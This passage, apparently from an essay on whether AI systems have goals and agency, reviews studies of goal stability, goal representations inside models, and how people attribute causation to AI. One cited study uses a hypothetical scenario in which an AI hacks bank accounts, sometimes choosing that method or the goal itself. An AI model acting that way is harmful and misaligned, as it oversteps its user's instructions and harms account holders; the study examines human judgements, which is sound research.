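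*Defining AI Agents* describes a scale that Chiappetta and Mahari developed for this sort of stability, based on case law and philosophical writing about intention. At level 0, a system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. An agent that stops halfway through a long list but can still say what the list was for would be near the bottom of the scale, whatever its score on ARC.

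In all these tests, somebody else supplied the goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, instead let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This is evidence that the models don't choose goals as people do, but not that they choose none, since a person can also choose the same thing every time.

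### Looking for goals inside a model

Realists about beliefs and desires will want to know what happens inside a model as well as what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square. About 97% of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids and about 79% on the largest. Turning or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal and the walls rather than to a superficial feature of the layout.

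When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from texts about games that keys are worth having. This looks like a second, weaker aim that competes with the one in the instructions, but it could also be a habit that the instructions failed to suppress. If the model is pursuing the key, it should find its way round new obstacles to reach it, which a habit would not necessarily make it do.

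Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred, but it usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. We would expect this if the model was trying to reach the goal with an inaccurate map. However, some of these matches must be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

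If the model uses this map, changing the map should change its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. So the map can be read from the model's activity, but it is not yet clear that the map guides what the model does.

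Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that writes computer programs, as it worked through lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any of several words is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, the components that pass information from one place in the text to another, whose activity seemed to represent the next task. From this activity, they could extract a correct description of the task before the model had written any code for it, about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line and over 90% of the time a little later.

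They then copied the activity from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model usually then carried out the same task in C++, with a success rate of up to 96%, as judged by another language model that counted partial successes. Because the two languages need different code, the activity seems to represent the task rather than the specific words to write. However, the model doesn't rely only on these 122 heads. It could still do most of the tasks when Sen Sharma and colleagues cut them off from the instructions, and its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250 heads.

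Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model doesn't carry its goal forward from word to word. It repeatedly works out the goal again from the instructions, compares it with what it has written so far, and does what remains. A system can have a goal even if it has to keep looking it up, just as a forgetful shopper who checks her list at every shelf is still trying to buy what is on it. A more serious limitation is that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way. This makes them seem much less set on achieving it, like a shopper who gives up whenever a shelf is empty.

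Realists who think agency requires internal states that represent goals and guide behaviour can take the study as evidence that at least one model has something like these states. The study isn't yet evidence of desires, because it doesn't show that the model wants its code to work in any sense beyond being guided by the instructions.

### Moving triangles

In an experiment published in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with an opening. When asked what had happened, nearly everyone told a story about characters who chase, fight, hide and escape. The viewers knew they were watching shapes, and the shapes had no goals.

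That many people regard chatbots as agents is therefore weak evidence that they are. Suppose people would see agency in a talking machine with probability 0.95 if it had agency and 0.85 if it didn't. If we initially think the machine is 50% likely to have agency, learning that people see agency in it raises that probability only to about 53%. People see agency in a chatbot far more readily than in a triangle, because its output includes the word "I" and statements of intention.

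Public judgements about AI also depend on how someone describes what the AI did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its user each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, people gave the user 82 on average and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they gave the AI about 80 and the user 51. The ratings were similar when the AI also chose the goal.

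It is sensible to hold someone more responsible for a method she chose herself, but the ratings also depended on who was human. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out, people consistently judged the person to be the greater cause, even when the person did just what the AI had done in the original story. More importantly, the stories stated that the AI had decided to hack the accounts. The answers therefore show what people think follows if an AI makes decisions, but they can't show whether any real AI does.

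### What better evidence could settle

We can tell whether a disagreement is about evidence or definitions by asking whether it would continue if both sides agreed on every experimental result.

Experiments can test whether the AI agent in the table is an agent by the causal definition. Engineers could change one of its tools so that the command for saving a file deletes it, give the agent a chance to notice, and see whether it switches to another command. Repeating this with many changes would show whether the agent's choices depend on their effects in general or only in familiar cases. Experiments can also settle whether the reasons a chatbot gives are the ones that influenced it, and whether an internal map guides a model's moves.

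These experiments would not settle every disagreement. A follower of Barandiaran and a follower of Anscombe could agree about everything a bacterium and an AI agent do, and about how each works, but still disagree about which is closer to being an agent. Someone also has to choose whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the system, and Kenton and colleagues' definition then gives a clear answer.

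Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that the problem goes further, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a strategy as any there, so a careless definition would imply that the mouse is pursuing cheese perfectly. Everitt and colleagues' formula avoids this mistake by giving no score, because R* equals R₀ and the formula would require dividing by zero. The experimenter has to add some cheese to learn anything.

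Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we could distinguish similar goals. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese or any food at all. Some of these differences are easy to test, for example by replacing the cheese with bread and seeing whether the mouse still comes. We could never test for every difference, but that is equally true of people. Someone who goes out to buy cheese has that goal even if she hasn't decided whether she would accept a cheaper kind.

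They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This may be true, but fit can be objective. A map of an underground railway usually gets the order of the stations right and the distances between them wrong, and both are facts about how the map fits the railway. Similarly, once we have specified the goal and a baseline for comparison, how well the goal predicts a system's behaviour is also a fact. As with Dennett's test, this leaves open how good the fit has to be before we call the system an agent.
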